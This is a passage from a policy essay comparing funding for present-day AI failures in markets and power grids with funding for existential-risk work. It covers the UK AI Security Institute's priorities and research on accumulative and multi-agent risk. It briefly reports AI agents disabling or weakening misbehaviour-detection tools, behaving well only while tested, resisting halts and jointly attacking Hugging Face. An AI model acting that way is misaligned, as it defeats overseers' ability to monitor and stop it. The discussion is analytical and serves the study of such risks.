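The clearest case of a funder changing its priorities is the AI Safety Institute, a British government body that began at the summit of November 2023. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, it was supposed to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms.

At first AISI mostly tested AI models. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, it announced grants for "systemic AI safety", meaning the safety of the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the danger depends on these surroundings as well as on the model. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* presents the grants as a complement to AISI's tests. For example, a test might show that a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a systemic project could then examine how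 well a power grid would withstand one.

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports modest funding of £4 million initially, rising to £8.5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists financial markets first among the systems AISI wanted to protect. AISI, which many people associate with extreme risks, was therefore paying for research on present-day infrastructure.

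In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would get a new team on criminal misuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said his department was dealing with through other programmes, including one that funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

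The change favoured crime and national security over bias, though it is unclear how much attention bias lost. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name described its existing work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected instead to a turn towards defence, and pointed out that AI in military and intelligence work brings security risks of its own.

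It is hard to blame any of this on fear of a takeover. In his letter, Kyle mentions risks that might come "from the models themselves" only near the end, after weapons, hackers and fraud. He presented the change as a way to help the economy grow. Caution about AI was politically out of favour that week, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just told a summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. The change also removed the word "safety" from the name of the institute that people worried about extinction had wanted.

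The critics are still partly right. The government ranked risks by severity and relevance to security, and put bias last. Someone ranking them by the number of people already affected would have set different priorities. The institute once covered both kinds of harm and dropped one to concentrate on the other, although concern about extinction wasn't the reason.

The UK government still cited risks to financial markets and energy grids after the institute was renamed. It justified the institute's new Challenge Fund by the disruption that AI failures could cause in those two sectors and in healthcare. The fund is worth £5 million, again with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

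The institute's fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, is about twice as large as both of these programmes together. Manifund reports that it has over £27 million. But the money comes from many backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and a company that funds alignment research would not necessarily have funded work on voltage control. The comparison would be more worrying if all the money came from a budget that could have paid for either.

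### Where the competition is real

The institute's staff, for example, must divide their time between present-day and existential risks. A specialist who spends a month testing whether a model can escape its controls has less time to study how a bank's trading agents might fail together. Outside donations can't fix this quickly if the institute can't hire enough people who understand both AI and finance.

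UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, helped run the £8.5 million systemic AI safety grants through its engineering council, which also funds research on power systems. A grant for AI safety could in principle take money from one on grids, but the sums are too small to matter much. The £8.5 million is less than a thousandth of UKRI's research budget, which Computer Weekly gives as £9.22 billion. In 2026 the government decided to move the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and UKRI to a new business and science department. The two used to share a department, so their budgets will now be more separate.

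The United States has a similar overlap. The National Science Foundation funds power engineering and also runs AI Forge, a joint programme with the military research agency DARPA that offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on making AI interpretable, controllable and robust. Whether these awards reduce funding for engineers depends on whether Congress provides new money or expects the foundation to use its existing budget.

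A staff shortage would probably hurt both sides most in computer security. Keeping an AI agent inside its test environment takes much the same skills as keeping intruders out of a utility's control room. After the incidents of 2026, AI companies urgently need people with these skills and can pay them far more than most utilities can. If utilities start losing security staff to AI companies, that would be a plain case of crowding out, although the staff might spend part of their time keeping AI agents from breaking into places like utility control rooms.

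## Problems and research that the two concerns share

Present-day AI failures and existential risk overlap if the failures can build up into an existential catastrophe. They also overlap, less dramatically, if the same research helps to prevent both. In the priority argument, they are separate problems.

### Collapse without a takeover

Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a turning point, such as the moment a superintelligence escapes control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

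| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| How it spreads | Quickly, into almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Why it can't be reversed | The system keeps gaining power and nothing holds it back | Each disruption leaves society less able to deal with the next |

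Disruptions add up when they come faster than people can repair the damage. Suppose each one uses up 12 percent of a country's original capacity to cope, and the country rebuilds 1 percentage point a month. If disruptions come once a year, it recovers fully every time. If they come every eight months, it ends each cycle 4 points worse off, and the 23rd disruption, though no bigger than the others, uses up the last of its capacity nearly 15 years after the first.

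In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, propaganda made with AI has left people unable to agree on basic facts, and hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, people riot, distrust keeps governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

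The blackouts and market crashes in this story are so destructive only because trust, jobs and government have already been damaged. The trigger is also a deliberate attack, unlike the causes of the blackouts in Ohio and Spain. Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment and doesn't say how likely it is or how much damage society could absorb first. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but someone who doubts both hypotheses could agree with her.

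One objection is that markets and grids have recovered from every failure so far, usually within hours or days. People also responded to some of these failures by adding safeguards such as price bands, so a failure can leave a system stronger. Kasirzadeh considers a broader version of this objection, that whole civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity.

She replies that the world is now much more connected, so trouble in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Recovery from an infrastructure failure or a market crash usually depends on other systems that still work. Repair crews need phones and fuel, and investors who buy after a crash need working banks. Past failures that happened separately, with plenty of help available, are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everything failed together. Simultaneous failures are also far more likely when they have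 a common cause. If three grids each had an independent 1 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, all three would collapse in the same year about once in a million years. If they shared one fatal software flaw, that could happen once in a hundred years.

This is a good reason to expect simultaneous failures to be worse, but it doesn't show that they would be permanent. COVID-19 spread around the world, and civilisation survived it. Like the takeover argument, the accumulative hypothesis has plenty of evidence for its first steps but none for its last.

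Someone could still use accumulative risk to defend putting present-day failures first, since preventing them might also prevent a collapse. But they would have to give up the premise that proven harm should come before speculative harm, because a permanent collapse is as speculative as a takeover.

### Making other dangers worse

Present-day AI could increase existential risk without causing a collapse itself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival but could lead to the use of weapons that do.

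Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could lead to such catastrophes. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers. Social media feeds that reward outrage could spread false claims about vaccines and weaken the response to a pandemic worse than COVID-19. A race to build AI could tempt developers to skimp on safety, which would make a takeover more likely. They expect AI to make little difference to natural dangers such as asteroids.

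They don't estimate the size of any of these effects, but even a small one could matter. Suppose the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 1 percent over a decade, and AI raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 percent. That increase of 0.1 percentage points is as large as the reduction in catastrophic risk that Shulman and Thornley hoped to achieve by spending up to $400 billion.

Markets and grids aren't among their main routes, but they could be. If a blackout like the Iberian one hit a nuclear-armed country during a crisis, its leaders might blame an enemy's hackers before engineers had found the cause. Preventing accidental blackouts would then slightly reduce the risk of war. But most ordinary failures, such as the faulty server that cost Knight Capital a fortune, are hard to connect to the end of civilisation.

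### What advanced AI can borrow from markets and grids

Research can overlap even if small failures never add up to a large one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and use flash crashes and blackouts as examples of connected systems failing. Kasirzadeh is one of their many co-authors, so the paper isn't entirely independent support for her view.

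Systems that each work properly can still do damage together. In 2010, many trading firms' programs paused as intended, and buyers disappeared from the market. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents could cause similar disasters even if every agent faithfully serves its owner. In one small experiment, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96 percent of factual questions about the articles, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60 percent. The score fell by only about 5 points with each rewrite, which someone testing a single rewrite might well accept.

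Grid engineers already study the whole network as well as its parts. AI developers could do the same by testing agents in groups, for instance to see what happens when one agent fails or turns hostile. Building the agents on different models would make them less likely to all fail in the same way.

But a grid operator has a map of the power lines, while AI agents can create new connections that would not be on any map, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of advanced AI agents acting as a collective in a way that posed an obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents working together would now be a strong candidate for such an example.

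**Events too fast for people.** Competition pushes firms to use programs that act faster than the people overseeing them, and giving a person a veto doesn't always help. Hammond and colleagues cite a US missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Exchanges and power grids avoid this problem by using automatic safeguards that respond to a simple measurement, such as a price or a frequency.

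AI companies can copy this up to a point. A program could cut off an agent's network access as soon as the agent tries to reach a forbidden address. Grid frequency shows whether supply matches demand, but no comparable measurement shows whether an agent's goals match its makers' intentions. A faster switch would also have been little use at OpenAI, because staff had weeks of warning signs and didn't understand them.

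**Conditions that tests left out.** A test can be misleading if it leaves out other programs that learn. A single Q-learning program will eventually find the best strategy, under fairly modest assumptions, if nothing else is learning. When several learn at once, each keeps changing the conditions for the others, and their strategies can cycle indefinitely. A trading program that did well on last year's prices might therefore do badly against rivals that adapt to it.

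The usual engineering precautions would help here. AI developers could test agents under unusual conditions and keep detailed logs, as NERC recommends for data centres, and release new systems gradually.

Unlike a protection relay, a capable AI agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. One response is a "honeypot", a test that gives the agent a chance to misbehave and suggests that nobody is watching. Relay engineers have never needed honeypots, but banks may if they start using trading agents that plan ahead.

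**Stopping without causing new harm.** Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could force AI systems to pause, or to return to an earlier strategy, when their behaviour passes a set limit, and cite the 2010 trading halt as a precedent. Experience with markets and grids suggests deciding in advance what will trigger a halt and having something ready to take over. If an AI agent schedules a hospital's staff, somebody should still be able to do it by hand. Restarting everything at once can also be dangerous, as NERC's advice on reconnecting data centres shows.

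Circuit breakers, however, are designed for programs that don't work against the halt. A trading program may sell early because it expects a halt, but it can't keep trading on an exchange that has stopped accepting orders. An AI agent with stolen passwords could carry on from another company's servers. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't switch off every copy. The two OpenAI agents that disabled or weakened tools for detecting misbehaviour show a simpler problem, which is that a safeguard can't be trusted if the system it is meant to control can turn it off.

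Sometimes people don't want a system to be easy to stop. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack disabled its leaders. Such a threat deters an enemy partly because it would be hard to call off. Engineers can't solve this problem with a better off switch, because the system is deliberately built without one.

Methods from AI safety can also be used in markets and grids. One example is interpretability, the study of how a trained system arrives at its outputs. Kasirzadeh points out that interpretability research began with ordinary social risks and produced methods that researchers now apply to existential ones. If those methods become reliable, a bank could use them to investigate why a small price change switched its trading model from "buy" to "strong sell".

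### Work that helps only one side

The choice between present and existential risks is still necessary despite this overlap, because much of the most useful work on crashes and blackouts has nothing to do with advanced AI. Trimming trees, correcting protection settings and limiting the size of traders' orders would do practically nothing to prevent a takeover.

Some work on AI takeover wouldn't help with present-day failures. A treaty banning superintelligence wouldn't stop a flash crash, and neither would research into whether a system much smarter than people could hide its goals from them, at least with today's trading programs. Takeover researchers also need to study agents that resist shutdown, a problem that most grid equipment doesn't pose because it operates according to its settings.

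Kasirzadeh proposes quite different ways to govern the two kinds of existential risk. For decisive risks, she wants international monitoring and central control of the most advanced AI, much like the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find. She thinks these can fit into one framework, but they would need different staff and separate budgets.

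The two concerns overlap mostly in work on AI agents, such as testing them in groups, limiting their access, detecting misbehaviour and practising shutdowns. This work is becoming more relevant to markets because firms may soon let agents trade. It is less relevant to grids for now, though better protection against hackers would already help utilities.

### Proposals for common ground

Researchers have been trying to reconcile the two camps for years. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was misplaced. He proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. The societalists could work together on changing attitudes among AI researchers, on safer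 designs, and on policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI. This might help people who worry about blackouts get along with people who worry about extinction, but it doesn't settle which concern should be funded first.

A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues have many connections and that it is a mistake to treat them as separate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about regulation, which has to deal with both kinds of risk. It argues that a coordinated approach would make inefficient specialisation less likely, but concedes there are "issues of resource allocation".

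*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows a practical idea from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same action for different reasons. For example, a bank regulator and someone who fears an AI takeover could both support a rule that companies must practise shutting down their AI agents, even if they disagree about the chance of extinction.

Such an agreement can still fail over details. The bank regulator would want inspectors to start with trading firms, while the other person would send them to the largest AI developers. If there are only enough inspectors for one of these jobs, the two will again disagree about which should come first.

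Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose handling both kinds of risk through ordinary risk management. A company that makes chemicals has to prevent spills this year and also plan for the day its business model stops working, and nobody finds this contradictory. They suggest placing each AI risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then deciding whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. One of their examples, which falls between the usual extremes, is that people could gradually lose control of water and electricity supplies as these come to rely more on AI.

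This method would at least make disagreements visible, because everyone would have to say where they placed each risk. It can't resolve them while experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ so widely. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and other critics link longtermism to eugenics. These critics think that even putting extinction on the same chart as discrimination concedes too much.

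### Disagreements that remain

Better communication wouldn't remove all of these tensions. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, say that the stereotypes of both camps are misleading, since many people fit neither and both camps support many of the same policies. Both want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. But the paper also finds that they disagree about values and about whether anyone will ever build AI agents that people can't control. People in AI safety tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people in AI ethics tend to put those who are worst off first. More evidence about agents could narrow the disagreement about control, but not the one about values.

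Critics in AI ethics also resent what they see as a fairly small, wealthy and highly educated group deciding which dangers count as humanity's most important. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers suffered professionally for pointing out present harms, often at companies that now spend heavily on existential risks, or at least claim to care about them. Those researchers may understandably distrust an offer of cooperation from the same companies.

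Funding also makes cooperation harder, because whoever pays for joint research has a large say in what it studies. Most of the philanthropic money comes from funders who worry about catastrophe. A joint programme they funded would probably study a trading agent that evades its limits rather than a badly set relay, even if the relay was more likely to cause the next blackout. The power engineers who could fix the relay mostly belong to neither camp, and a programme on present-day failures would need them at least as much as either camp.
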